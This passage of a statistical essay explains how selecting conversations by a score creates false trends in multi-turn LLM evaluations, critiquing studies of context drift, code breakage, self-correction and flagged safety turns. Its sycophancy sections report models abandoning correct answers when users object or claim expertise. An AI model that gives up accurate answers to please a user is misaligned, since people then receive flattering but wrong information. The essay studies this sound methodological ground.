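Independent noise in the selection turn's score should produce a jump at the next scored turn, followed by a flat line. Nothing else in the table produces this pattern. If a study selects on turn 1 and next scores turn 4, the jump will fall between those two turns, and it may look like a gradual change if the chart joins the points with a line.

Nesselroade and colleagues concluded that studies with more than two measurements should use the first only for selection and start the chart at the second. Noise on turn 1 then can't contribute to any change on the chart, even if the conversations' true levels rise or fall later. In the last row of the table, a chart that starts at turn 2 correctly shows the group getting worse. But this method works only if the noise is independent from turn to turn. In the first-order process, the chart would still show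 the group rising by 11.7 points between turns 2 and 5, even though the average over all conversations was flat.

The flat part of the curve doesn't establish that each conversation's level is stable. The group's average would also jump to −12 and stay there if each level followed a random walk and the scores had independent noise. The conversations would keep drifting apart, which would widen the spread of scores within the group without changing its average.

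A model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, so a reply that was bad only by chance can make later replies worse. This real effect is called carry-over. Nesselroade and colleagues excluded it from their models by assuming that a measurement error at one time does not influence the person's true state later, though they noted that this assumption might fail if people learn their scores. If a third of the first turn's 18 points of bad luck carried over to every later turn, the group would jump from −30 to −18 and stay there. The curve would have the same shape as before, but 6 of the remaining 18 points would be caused by the first reply.

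A gradual slope is harder to interpret because it can come from a temporary state that fades in the selected conversations, a real change in all conversations, or the way the researcher computed the score. For example, if the true pattern is the jump in the first row but the chart shows a running average of all scores so far, the group goes from −30 to −21, −18, −16.5 and −15.6. This looks like a slow recovery because each average includes the bad first score, with less and less weight.

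*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* shows that the correlation between one turn and the next depends heavily on the metric. In 202 conversations between people and chatbots, this correlation, calculated within each conversation and then averaged, ranged from 0.06 for a measure of how much each message differs in meaning from the previous one to 0.93 for running totals. For metrics averaged over the last 20 turns, it was 0.91. For safety classifiers that score each message separately, the paper gives an expected range of 0.3 to 0.6, which it infers from the type of metric and did not measure.

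These within-conversation correlations differ from r, the correlation between turns across conversations. A fixed difference in level between conversations raises r but leaves the correlation within each conversation near zero. A researcher can therefore compare the two to predict the shape of the curve. If r is 0.4 and the within-conversation correlation is about zero, the selected group's average should jump once and then stay flat. If the within-conversation correlation is well above zero, part of the return will be gradual. Researchers need long conversations to estimate the within-conversation correlation, because the estimate comes out too low in short ones.

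Some evidence suggests that a model's state fades quickly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely models kept to their usual assistant persona by projecting their internal activations onto a single axis. Across 15,000 user messages per model, the meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on this axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply. The paper concludes that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

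That would favour a single jump over a slow return if users' messages varied independently, but they probably don't. If they did, the latest message should explain roughly 27% to 38% of the change in position between turns, about half as much as it explains of the position itself. The much lower figure of 10% would be expected if neighbouring messages resemble each other, as they do when someone talks about a distressing subject for several turns. Scores can then return slowly because the user changes the subject slowly, even if the model keeps no state of its own.

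### When the return is real

Regression to the mean does not require measurement error, as the weights in Lord's school showed. Furby argued that an extreme score partly reflects a rare combination of circumstances that tends not to last. Nesselroade and colleagues accepted this as a possible cause but not a necessary one, since some circumstances reinforce themselves, as when differences grow.

*A New View of Statistics*, a guide for sports scientists, calls regression to the mean an artefact if the noise comes only from the instrument, but says it is in a sense real if people's fitness changed between the two tests.

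Whether a conversation improved after a low score depends on what caused the low score. If a judge model misread a good first reply, the conversation did not improve at turn 2. If the model happened to word its first reply badly, the second reply is better, but the model was no more likely to answer well at turn 2 than at turn 1. If the user was hostile for three turns and then calmed down, the change in conditions made the model less likely to answer badly.

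In the third case, the group's conversations did improve. The mistake is to conclude that the model tends to recover over a conversation, because while hostile users were calming down, an equal number of calm users may have been turning hostile in conversations that the selection rule left out.

### Drift that settles at an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Drift No More?* that models really do return to a stable level. They studied context drift, the gradual departure of a model's replies from the user's original goal. They argued that drift levels off at an equilibrium, whereas many researchers assume that it accumulates as a conversation gets longer. They modelled drift as a process with restoring forces that pull a model back when it has strayed far.

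The researchers measured drift by comparing the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, on the same conversation history. At each turn, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next pieces of text, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They used GPT-4.1 as a point of comparison, not as the correct answer. They also had a judge model, o1, rate quality from 1 to 5.

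They used two tasks. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user's instructions conflicted more and more with these rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. The second task used τ-Bench, a test in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that handles shop orders or flight bookings. The tested models played the customer and had to stick to an assigned goal and personality. In some runs of both tasks, the researchers inserted a reminder of the original goal at two preset turns.

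Divergence did not keep growing in either task. On τ-Bench, it stayed within a fairly narrow band, averaging 5.8 to 6.9 depending on the model. Reminders lowered these averages by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

Dongre and colleagues do not report selecting conversations by score, so the false change that such selection produces does not explain these averages. The comparison with reminders also avoids the flight instructors' mistake, because the reminders came at preset turns whether or not the model had just done badly.

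The evidence for a restoring force is less secure. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict, from the divergence at each turn, how much it would change by the next. A negative slope means that high values tend to be followed by falls, which they interpreted as a restoring force. The estimated equilibrium is the divergence at which the line predicts no change.

Independent noise around a fixed level also gives a negative slope. The next value doesn't depend on the current one, so when the current value is one point higher, the change is one point lower on average, and the slope is −1. The current and next values contribute equally to the variance of the change, so the fitted line explains half of it (R² = 0.5). A slow return gives a slope closer to zero. The first-order process in the table, which keeps 0.8 of its distance from the fixed level each turn, has a slope of −0.2.

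| Model | Condition | Slope | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The mathematical bound in Dongre and colleagues' paper assumes that a model's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor between 0 and 1 each turn, so the slope should lie between −1 and 0, but only one of the six reported slopes does. Three of the six are within 0.05 of −1, and two of those have an R² of almost exactly 0.5. The other three are steeper, which would mean that a model overshoots its equilibrium on the next turn.

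The steeper slopes may reflect how little data there is. All six rank correlations in the paper are values that seven data points can produce, so each line appears to be fitted to the seven steps of an eight-turn series. In a series that short, even a random walk usually has a negative fitted slope, because the highest of a few values is more likely to be followed by a lower value than a higher one. The small number of points also makes the equilibrium estimates uncertain. The paper describes a consistent downward shift with reminders, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B went up.

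One of the paper's charts shows the running average of divergence settling at a different value for each model. A running average settles whenever the underlying values fluctuate around a constant, with or without a restoring force.

The main finding holds despite these objections. Divergence didn't grow over eight turns of increasingly awkward instructions, which is evidence against runaway drift at that length. But the regressions are not evidence that a model which strays on one turn is then gradually pulled back. They fit equally well with a model that departs from the reference by an independent random amount on every turn. The equations allow an immediate return to the average to be described as a very strong restoring force, but that description would apply to any set of independent measurements.

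### Separating a restoring force from a selection effect

Two different populations of conversations can produce the same curve for a selected group. In one, every conversation loses a fifth of its distance from the mean at each turn and nothing disturbs it again. In the other, the first-order process from the table, conversations lose the same fifth but new disturbances keep pushing them away from the mean. In both, a group selected for starting 30 points below the mean will average 24, 19.2 and 15.4 points below it over the next three turns. Nesselroade and colleagues noted that either kind of process can produce falling correlations, although conversations become more alike only when there are no new disturbances.

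The two cases differ in the spread across all conversations. Without new disturbances, the SD shrinks from 15 to 12, 9.6 and 7.7. With them, it stays at 15, because other conversations move away from the mean as the selected ones return to it. The statistician Horace Secrist overlooked this second case in a 1933 book on business, as Kelly and Price (2005) recount. He noticed that firms with very high profits tended to earn less the next year while firms with very low profits did better, and concluded that all companies were converging on mediocrity. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year, but prominent economists later repeated it.

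The average over all conversations can also help distinguish a restoring force from a selection effect. If an opening message pushes every conversation away from its usual level, a restoring force will move the average back. Selection can't cause that movement, because the average includes every conversation. A flat average doesn't rule out a restoring force, since the conversations may have been at equilibrium from the start.

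Ko and Geiping (2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*) found movement towards a stable endpoint without selecting anything by score. They had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and represented every reply as a point in a space of meanings. The different models' debates began in a shared region, then separated as each model's replies moved towards their own area. When they repeated selected settings with three random seeds, the debates ended in comparable areas. The pattern also persisted when they dropped the instructions to argue for or against.

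Ko and Geiping's numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take values above 1 as a sign of separate areas. The average squared distance already includes that spread, so the ratio can't fall below 1 even if the areas overlap completely. The paths and the repeated runs are therefore better evidence for separate endpoints than this score.

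Neither the spread nor the overall average can show how a single conversation responds to a bad turn. To measure that, a researcher has to insert a poor reply into randomly chosen conversations and compare their later scores with those of branches that continue from a normal reply. Because the choice is random, the two groups do not differ systematically before the poor reply is inserted. If their scores differ at first and then converge over several turns, something is restoring the model's behaviour. If the scores are equal from the very next turn, the poor reply had no lasting effect. If the scores stay apart, the effect of the poor reply persists.

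## Conversations kept because the first answer was right or wrong

Many multi-turn tests mark each answer as a pass or a fail. Researchers then keep the conversations that began with a right answer, to see how many go wrong, or those that began with a wrong one, to see how many the model corrects. A group chosen this way starts at 100% or 0%, so its pass rate can only move in one direction.

### A model with a constant pass rate

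Suppose a model works through 2,000 conversations, each about a different task. Half the tasks are easy, and the model passes them with probability 0.95 on every turn. The other half are hard, and it passes them with probability 0.55 on every turn. The model does not change during the conversations.

At turn 1 the model passes 950 easy tasks and 550 hard ones. Of these 1,500 tasks, it passes 1,205 again at turn 2, or 80.3%. It fails 50 easy tasks and 450 hard ones at turn 1, and passes 295 of these 500 at turn 2, or 59%.

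| Tasks kept | Number | Pass rate, turn 1 | Pass rate, every later turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at turn 1 | 1,500 | 100% | 80.3% |
| Failed at turn 1 | 500 | 0% | 59.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 75% | 75% |

Between the two turns, the model goes from right to wrong on 295 tasks and from wrong to right on another 295, so its overall pass rate doesn't change. But a researcher who kept only the tasks it passed at first would report that it loses a fifth of its right answers, and one who kept only the tasks it failed at first would report that it corrects most of its mistakes. The first rate is lower only because the model initially passed three times as many tasks as it failed.

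The same result follows from a formula. Let μ be the average pass probability over all tasks, and V the variance of the pass probabilities between tasks (0.75 and 0.04 in the example). A task with pass probability p passes two given turns with probability p², and the average of p² over all tasks is μ² + V. Dividing this by μ, the share of tasks that pass turn 1, gives the later pass rate of the passed group. The failed group's rate follows in the same way:

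later pass rate after a pass = μ + V/μ

later pass rate after a fail = μ − V/(1 − μ)

These come from setting x to 1 or 0 in the earlier equation μ + r(x − μ), where r is V/(μ(1 − μ)), or 0.21 in the example. The equation is exact for pass/fail scores, whatever the distribution, because the first score has only two possible values and a straight line fits any two points.

Since V can't be negative, tasks that passed at turn 1 will later pass at least as often as tasks in general. A model with 90% accuracy can therefore show a false loss of at most 10% of its right answers and a false repair of up to 90% of its wrong ones. It reaches both limits if all tasks are equally hard for it, because the first result is then pure chance. The limit on false losses holds as long as r is not negative, and readers can use it to check published figures because most studies report accuracy.

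False losses grow much larger if a researcher counts a task as lost once it fails on any later turn. In the example, 55% of the tasks that passed at turn 1 will fail at least once by turn 8, although the pass rate is 80.3% on each of those turns.

### When each answer depends on the one before

The example assumes that the result of one turn has no influence on the next. The opposite assumption is that only the latest result matters. In this two-state model, a task that is passing fails on the next turn with probability a, and a task that is failing passes on the next turn with probability b. The overall pass rate stops changing when losses and repairs balance, which happens at

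long-run pass rate L = b/(a + b)

The distance from L shrinks by the same factor at every turn, so for any group of tasks

pass rate at turn t = L + (pass rate at turn 1 − L) × (1 − a − b)^(t − 1)

The pass rate starts at 1 for the passed group and 0 for the failed group, and both rates converge on L. This is the pass/fail version of the first-order process in the previous section. If a is 0.197 and b is 0.59, L is 75% and the results for turns 1 and 2 are the same as in the example with easy and hard tasks. The two models first give different results at turn 3.

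| Model and group | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks, passed group | 100% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Easy and hard tasks, failed group | 0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Two-state model, passed group | 100% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 75.2% | 75% |
| Two-state model, failed group | 0% | 59.0% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 75% |

Real conversations probably fall somewhere between the two. A model that edits its own earlier code is likely to keep a working program working, as the two-state model describes. But some tasks are always too hard or always easy for a model, as Cacioli's repeated tests showed, and these tasks keep the two groups apart however long the conversation lasts.

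In the two-state model, overall accuracy can also show a real decline without any selection. If 90% of all tasks pass at the start and L is 75%, the overall pass rate will fall towards 75%. To distinguish this case from one in which overall accuracy is flat, a researcher needs not only the loss rate but also the repair rate and the share of tasks that passed at the start.

### Programs that break over eight requests

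Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, reported results for a full set of conversations and for a subset chosen by the first score. "Regression" in their title is the software engineering term for a change that breaks working code, and is unrelated to regression to the mean.

They gave six models 542 short Python tasks from two standard benchmarks. After a model wrote its first program, they used seven fixed follow-up requests to ask it to validate inputs, accept more kinds of input, cache results, add a feature, turn the code into a class, add logging and usage statistics, and speed up the algorithm. At every turn they ran the benchmark's original tests, changing only how the tests called the code once it became a class. A program's score is the share of these tests it passes. Each model had one conversation per task, at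 temperature zero.

| Model | Average score, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 | Change, turns 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 72.4% | −17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 75.8% | −11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 57.9% | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 51.7% | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 31.6% | −44.5 |

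Choosing conversations by their first score can't have produced these falls, because the averages include all 542 tasks. The models' programs did get worse on the original tests. It is less clear whether the length of the conversation made them worse, since all conversations had the same requests in the same order. Ma and colleagues labelled a sample of 384 failures by hand and found that in 28.6% of them, new validation code rejected inputs that are valid under the task. A request for validation might cause the same failures at turn 2 as at turn 7.

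They also write that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour, but two of their models recovered a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B rose from 24.7% at turn 3 to 56.8% at turn 6, and Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% to 66.5%. Turn noise can't explain rises of this size in an average over 542 tasks.

Ma and colleagues then looked only at tasks for which a model's first program had passed every test, to exclude tasks that the model could not do from the start. Llama-3.1-8B had 333 such tasks. At turn 8 it failed at least one test on 81.7% of them and every test on 34.2%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed at least one test at turn 8 on between 45.9% and 47.8% of their initially perfect tasks.

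These loss rates combine programs that a later request broke with programs that were perfect at turn 1 by luck. Llama's first program was perfect on 61% of all tasks, so by the limit on false losses, luck could account for losses on at most 39% of the selected tasks. That leaves at least 43 of the 81.7 percentage points as real breakage. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, at least 22 points remain. The real share is probably well above these minimums, because the model is revising a program already in the conversation, and a program that was correct by luck stays correct until an edit breaks it.

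The restricted figures also need some caution. A model's share of perfect tasks can't be larger than its average score, but for at least one of the three 32-billion-parameter models it is.

Dividing the tasks by something other than the first score avoids the problem of luck. Ma and colleagues divided them by the length of the benchmark's own solution. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 88.3% to 77.4% on tasks with solutions of one to three lines, and from 82.5% to 62.7% on those with nine lines or more. The solution lengths were set before any model answered, so neither group started with unusually good or bad luck.

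In the same study, one model's first scores varied between runs. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.6% at turn 1 in the main run and between 90.5% and 91.2% in three other runs, although the first prompts were identical and the temperature was zero. Llama, which the researchers ran on their own computer, averaged 76.1% in all four runs. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in DeepSeek's online service. But the three other runs agree to within 0.7 points, and independent random variation across 542 tasks would rarely shift the average by three points or more, so something in the service may also have changed between runs.

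### Right answers that a model gives up when challenged

Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user at the expense of accuracy, often select a model's correct answers, object to them, and count how many the model abandons. They also need to know how many correct answers the model would have changed if asked again without an objection, so that they can work out how many of the reversals the objection caused.

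Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, waited until seven models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly, then gave them arguments for wrong options. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and objected in four ways, including claiming expertise and saying that the answer was upsetting. They raised the same objections to a smaller number of wrong answers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by inserting six lines that asserted an answer without attributing it to anyone. For comparison, they ran a plain repeat that asked the model to double-check and give its final answer.

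| Study | Right answers lost after the challenge | Wrong answers repaired | After a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | 17.5% to 97.3%, depending on the model | Not studied | None in the main results |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 41.8% and 43.1% | 12.5% and 14.0% | None reported |
| Hu and Qu | 66.5% (wrong answer asserted) | 63.1% (right answer asserted) | 10.3% lost, 7.6% repaired |

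Hu and Qu's plain repeat shows that most of the losses in their study were not going to happen anyway. It also shows that asking again is not harmless. In the two-state model, a loss rate of 10.3% and a repair rate of 7.6% balance at an accuracy of about 42%. A set of questions on which the models start at 80% would drop to about 73% after one request to double-check, with no one disagreeing. (The drop would probably slow down over further repeats, because answers that survive one repeat are likely to be firmer than average.)

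Nikeghbal and colleagues deny that their high rates are a selection artefact, because Llama-3.1-8B qualified for the test on only 59% of questions and still lost 97.3% of its right answers on them. They are right about Llama, since its accuracy was at least 59% and luck in the first answer could therefore explain a loss of at most 41%. The same calculation is much less reassuring for the steadiest model, Qwen3.5-35B. It qualified on 83% of questions, which allows a false loss of up to 17%, and its observed loss was 17.5%. Luck is unlikely to explain nearly all of this loss, since every question would have to be equally uncertain for the model, but the study has no plain repeat to test it.

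Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that objections do about three times as much harm as good, because the models lose right answers at about three times the rate at which they repair wrong ones. Whether this follows depends on the models' starting accuracy as well as the two rates. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the repair rate is three times the loss rate, yet accuracy stays the same. The conclusion does hold once starting accuracy is included. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 43.2% of its right answers and Llama-3.2-1B lost 51.4%, counting those withdrawn without a replacement. At those rates, losses and repairs would balance at an accuracy of 21% to 22%. The models scored 46.6% and 56.0% when the researchers first screened the questions, so objecting to every answer would have brought both down to about 33%, if the questions tested were typical. Selecting right answers can't cause such a fall in overall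 accuracy, but asking the models twice could account for some of it.

Comparisons between two challenges to the same first answers don't have this weakness, because any luck in the first answers is the same on both sides. Qwen gave up 49.7% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 37.7% after the emotional objection, while Llama gave up 37.8% after "Are you sure?" and 52.4% after the emotional objection. Likewise, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the opposing argument raised its losses by an average of 7.1 points, compared with presenting the same argument unattributed.

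### Luck that stays until someone objects

A redraw of the first answer starts again from the text before it, so it shows how often the model would have answered differently by chance. A plain repeat doesn't measure this, because the model can see its first answer and may copy it, even if that answer was right or wrong only by chance.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave each model a question, its answer and a one-line challenge, and compared its next answer with the one it gave to the same text without the challenge. On the hardest arithmetic problems, three of the models changed at most 1.1% of their answers when there was no challenge, although answering the question afresh would have produced a different answer in 27% to 41% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% without a challenge. A reversal rate that doesn't subtract these unprompted changes would therefore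 be almost right for those three models but much too high for Haiku.

In a group chosen for right first answers, the false fall can therefore be close to zero after a neutral repeat, even though many of the answers were lucky. An objection can make the fall appear. If the objection only makes the model reconsider the question, a model that was right by luck will go back to the wrong answer it usually gives, and a researcher will count the change as giving in to the user.

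Huang and Zhang found evidence of regression to the mean in models' verdicts on 240 short moral dilemmas. They sampled each model's verdict 21 times per dilemma, then used one of its less common verdicts as its first answer. When a user politely disagreed with that verdict, nine of ten models switched to their usual one 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than they did without the remark. What the remark said made little difference. Two OpenAI models dropped about 39% of these verdicts even when the user agreed with them. Huang and Zhang conclude that reversals of such answers are mostly regression towards the model's own usual distribution of answers.

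Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to separate a model's return to its usual answer from a real correction. Such a return repairs mistakes on problems the model usually gets right and creates them on problems it usually gets wrong. They averaged over both kinds of problem so that the two effects would cancel, assuming the tendency to return is equally strong in both. After this averaging, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones when a user disagreed, by 51.1 points, and it usually redid the calculation first. Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

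In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) give evidence on how much uncertain first answers matter overall. They sampled seven models' answers to each question 50 or 100 times before any challenge. Then, in a new conversation with four answer options, they suggested a fifth that was always wrong and counted how often the model switched to it. Switching was more common on questions that the model had not always answered the same way, by 10.6 to 27.5 points on average in the four subject areas. But most of the switching was on questions that the model had always answered the same way, where repeated sampling gave no sign that the first answer was lucky. Leaving out the other questions lowered the average switch rate only slightly, for example from 31.3% to 29.0% on medical diagnosis and from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics.

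This suggests that luck in the first answer explains a small part of sycophancy on typical benchmark questions and a larger part on questions near the limit of what a model can do. But Guo and colleagues' test differs from the usual one because they did not select conversations by whether the first answer was right, and a model could not have chosen the fifth option by chance the first time. They also had no condition that added the option without recommending it.

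Most studies don't fully control for what happens without a challenge. Huang and Zhang compared 14 earlier studies and found none that replayed the same conversation with the challenge deleted, though seven had something similar. One of the 14, the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, had no such control when it found that models reversed 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?"

A control can also fail if it removes the challenge but changes other things too. When Hu and Qu replaced their plain repeat with six harmless reminders, such as to read the question carefully, the loss of right answers rose from 10.3% to 19.7%. Subtracting these control rates from the 66.5% lost under the challenge gives an effect of 56 or 47 points. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, and found that models agreed 14 to 49 points more often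 with objections that named an alternative answer than with objections that didn't. Moving the instruction on how to format the answer from the objection to the original question made one small model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The safest neutral repeat therefore keeps the format, instructions and final request exactly as they are in the challenge.

### Retrying only the wrong answers

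Studies of self-correction often give a model a second attempt only at the questions it got wrong, so accuracy can rise but never fall. In the example with easy and hard tasks, retrying the 500 failures would turn 295 of them into passes and raise accuracy from 75% to 89.8%, even though the model had not improved. Retrying all 2,000 tasks would leave accuracy at 75%.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested whether small models can learn from their mistakes by having them retry only the questions they first got wrong. Eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, logic and sport. After each wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that was not supposed to give the answer away, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy over all questions rose by 4.4 points on average.

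To find out how much of this a second attempt would achieve without a hint, the researchers replaced the hint with a message saying that the previous answer was incorrect and asking for the final answer again. This minimal retry raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average, more than half as much as the hints. The remaining two points are only a rough estimate of what the hints added, because the minimal retry covered 31 of the 40 combinations of model and question set and asked for the answer alone, while the attempts with hints included step-by-step reasoning.

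Igitkhanian and Arakelyan point out that the minimal retry was not neutral either. Only wrong answers received the message, so it gave the model true information about the right answer. On a yes/no question this reveals the answer, and on a question with five options it improves the odds of a correct blind guess from one in five to one in four. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points on the sports questions, which had two possible answers, compared with 1.6 points on the other question sets.

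A neutral retry would ask the same question again without saying whether the first answer was right. If the first answer is no longer visible, the retry measures how many mistakes were bad luck. If it is still visible, the model will correct fewer mistakes, as in Hu and Qu's plain repeat, which repaired only 7.6% of wrong answers. Telling the model that it was wrong adds the effect of that information to either figure. Aamir and Bin Adil's objections fall between a neutral retry and telling the model it was wrong, because their simulated user disputed right and wrong answers alike, so the model could not infer from an objection whether its answer was right.

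The most successful remedy in Ma and colleagues' programming study raises a similar question. Whenever a new program passed fewer tests than the one before, their "verification gate" showed the model its last working program and let it try once more. The gate kept the second attempt only if it passed at least as many tests as the first. DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9% with the gate and 75.8% without it, and Llama at 47.3% and 31.6%. The programs a user would receive are better by these tests. But keeping the better of two attempts raises the score even if the model gains nothing from seeing its last working program, so the comparison doesn't show how much that helped. To find out, the researchers would need to give the model a second attempt under the same rule without showing it that program, at a temperature above zero so that the two attempts can differ.

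The other remedy was to remind the model of all earlier requirements at each turn. Its apparent benefit for DeepSeek-V3 nearly disappears after accounting for the starting scores. The model finished 4.3 points higher with reminders than without, but it had also started 3.6 points higher, before receiving any reminder. Its score fell 11.1 points over the conversation with reminders and 11.8 points without.

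## Conversations chosen or lined up by a flagged turn

In the examples so far, the selection turn had a fixed position, usually the first. People who investigate harmful conversations more often start from a flagged turn, wherever it falls, and look at the turns on both sides of it. They may flag every turn above a threshold, the worst turn of each conversation, or the first turn above a threshold. Each rule makes a model whose behaviour never changes appear to change in a different way. In the first two examples below, a judge model gives every reply a concern score, where higher is worse. The scores have a mean of 20 and an SD of 10 on every turn.

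### Every turn above a threshold

Suppose a researcher flags every reply that scores above 40 and averages the scores of the three turns before and after each flag. If scores are normally distributed, the researcher flags 2.3% of replies, and these average 43.7, which is 23.7 points above the mean. The average score on a nearby turn exceeds the mean by 23.7 points multiplied by the correlation between scores that many turns apart. Suppose the correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 at distances of one, two and three turns.

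| Turns from the flagged turn | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average around a flag | 27.1 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 43.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Average over all turns | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A reader who sees only the upper row would say that the model escalated over three turns and then recovered. A moderator who sent the user a warning after each flag would see the next score drop by nearly ten points and, like the flight instructors, could wrongly credit the warning.

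The path is symmetrical because a correlation has no direction in time. The score on turn 8 can be predicted from the score on turn 5 as well as the reverse. So as long as scores have the same mean and spread on every turn, the turns before a flag are as close to the average as the turns after it.

The symmetry is exact only for normal curves. If users become upset suddenly and calm down slowly, the average concern score will rise faster before the flag than it falls afterwards. This can happen even if the average over all conversations stays flat, so the asymmetry doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed.

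Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use a threshold to detect brief events in brain recordings and then average the signal around those events. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) points out that the threshold selects only some of the paths the signal could take around an event, so their average differs from the one the researcher wanted. In the paper's simulated example of one signal influencing another, researchers can recover the influence at every point around the event only if they select on the influencing signal. By analogy, a study of how users' messages affect a model's replies should choose its stretches of conversation by what the user wrote, because choosing them by how bad the reply was distorts the relationship.

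### The worst turn of each conversation

If the researcher instead lines up ten-turn conversations on their worst turns, and the ten scores are independent normal noise, the worst turns average 35.4, because the highest of ten such scores averages 1.54 SDs above the mean. All ten turns together average 20, so the other nine average 18.3. The chart is flat at 18.3 before the worst turn, jumps by 17 points at that turn, and returns to 18.3 afterwards.

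This jump comes only from turn noise, not from differences in level between conversations. With a between-turn correlation of 0.4 and no other dependence between turns, the noise has an SD of 7.7. The worst turns then average 31.9, and the others average 18.7.

Keeping all the conversations removes the false change that comes from selecting on an early score, but it doesn't remove the false jump at the worst turn. That jump comes from choosing a different turn in each conversation because of its score, and every conversation has a worst turn.

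The same arithmetic affects two common summaries. One is the rise from the first turn to the peak, which can never be negative and averages 15.4 points in this example. The other is the peak itself, which grows with the length of the conversation:

| Turns in the conversation | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the worst turn | 31.6 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 42.5 |

Users of long conversations face a higher risk of seeing at least one bad reply, even though no single reply has become riskier. A researcher who compared short and long conversations by their worst replies would therefore mistakenly conclude that long conversations make the model more dangerous.

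When scores are pure noise, choosing conversations by their average score over all turns makes the selected group's scores too high but creates no trend from turn to turn, because luck on each turn counts equally towards the average. If the researcher keeps the 10% of conversations with the highest averages, every turn in that group averages 25.5, while new conversations of the same kind would average 20.

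*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes data that could be selected by whole conversation or by single turn. The researchers split each audit conversation into exchanges of one user message and one reply, and a judge model scored each exchange separately on a mental-health rubric. The averages of these scores closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. Selecting transcripts by a high overall score should therefore create little false change between turns, unless the overall score depends more on some turns than on others. But the paper presents the separate scores as a way to locate risk within a conversation, and anyone who uses the highest score to do this is picking the worst turn.

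### The first flag

Many safety tests mark each reply as acceptable or flag it as unacceptable, and researchers then describe what happens before and after the first flag. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving an unacceptable reply on every turn, regardless of what happened earlier. The rate of flagged replies is zero before the first flag, by definition, and 10% after it. The first unacceptable reply therefore seems to make later ones more likely, even though the model's chance of giving one never changed.

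If conversations differ in risk, the apparent jump is larger. Suppose each conversation has its own fixed rate, and these rates follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has an average of 10%. Half of the conversations have a rate below 7.4%, and about 13% have a rate above 20%. The formula from the previous section, μ + V/μ, gives the later rate among conversations flagged at turn 1. With an average μ of 0.1 and a variance V of 0.0082, this is 18.2%. The flag doesn't change any conversation's rate, but risky conversations are more likely to be flagged at turn 1, so they make up more of the flagged group.

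The same calculation works for a first flag on any turn. For conversations first flagged at turn t, the rate on each later turn is 2/(10 + t). For conversations with no flag up to and including turn t, the rate is 1/(10 + t).

| Turn t | Later rate if the first flag came at turn t | Later rate if there was no flag by turn t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

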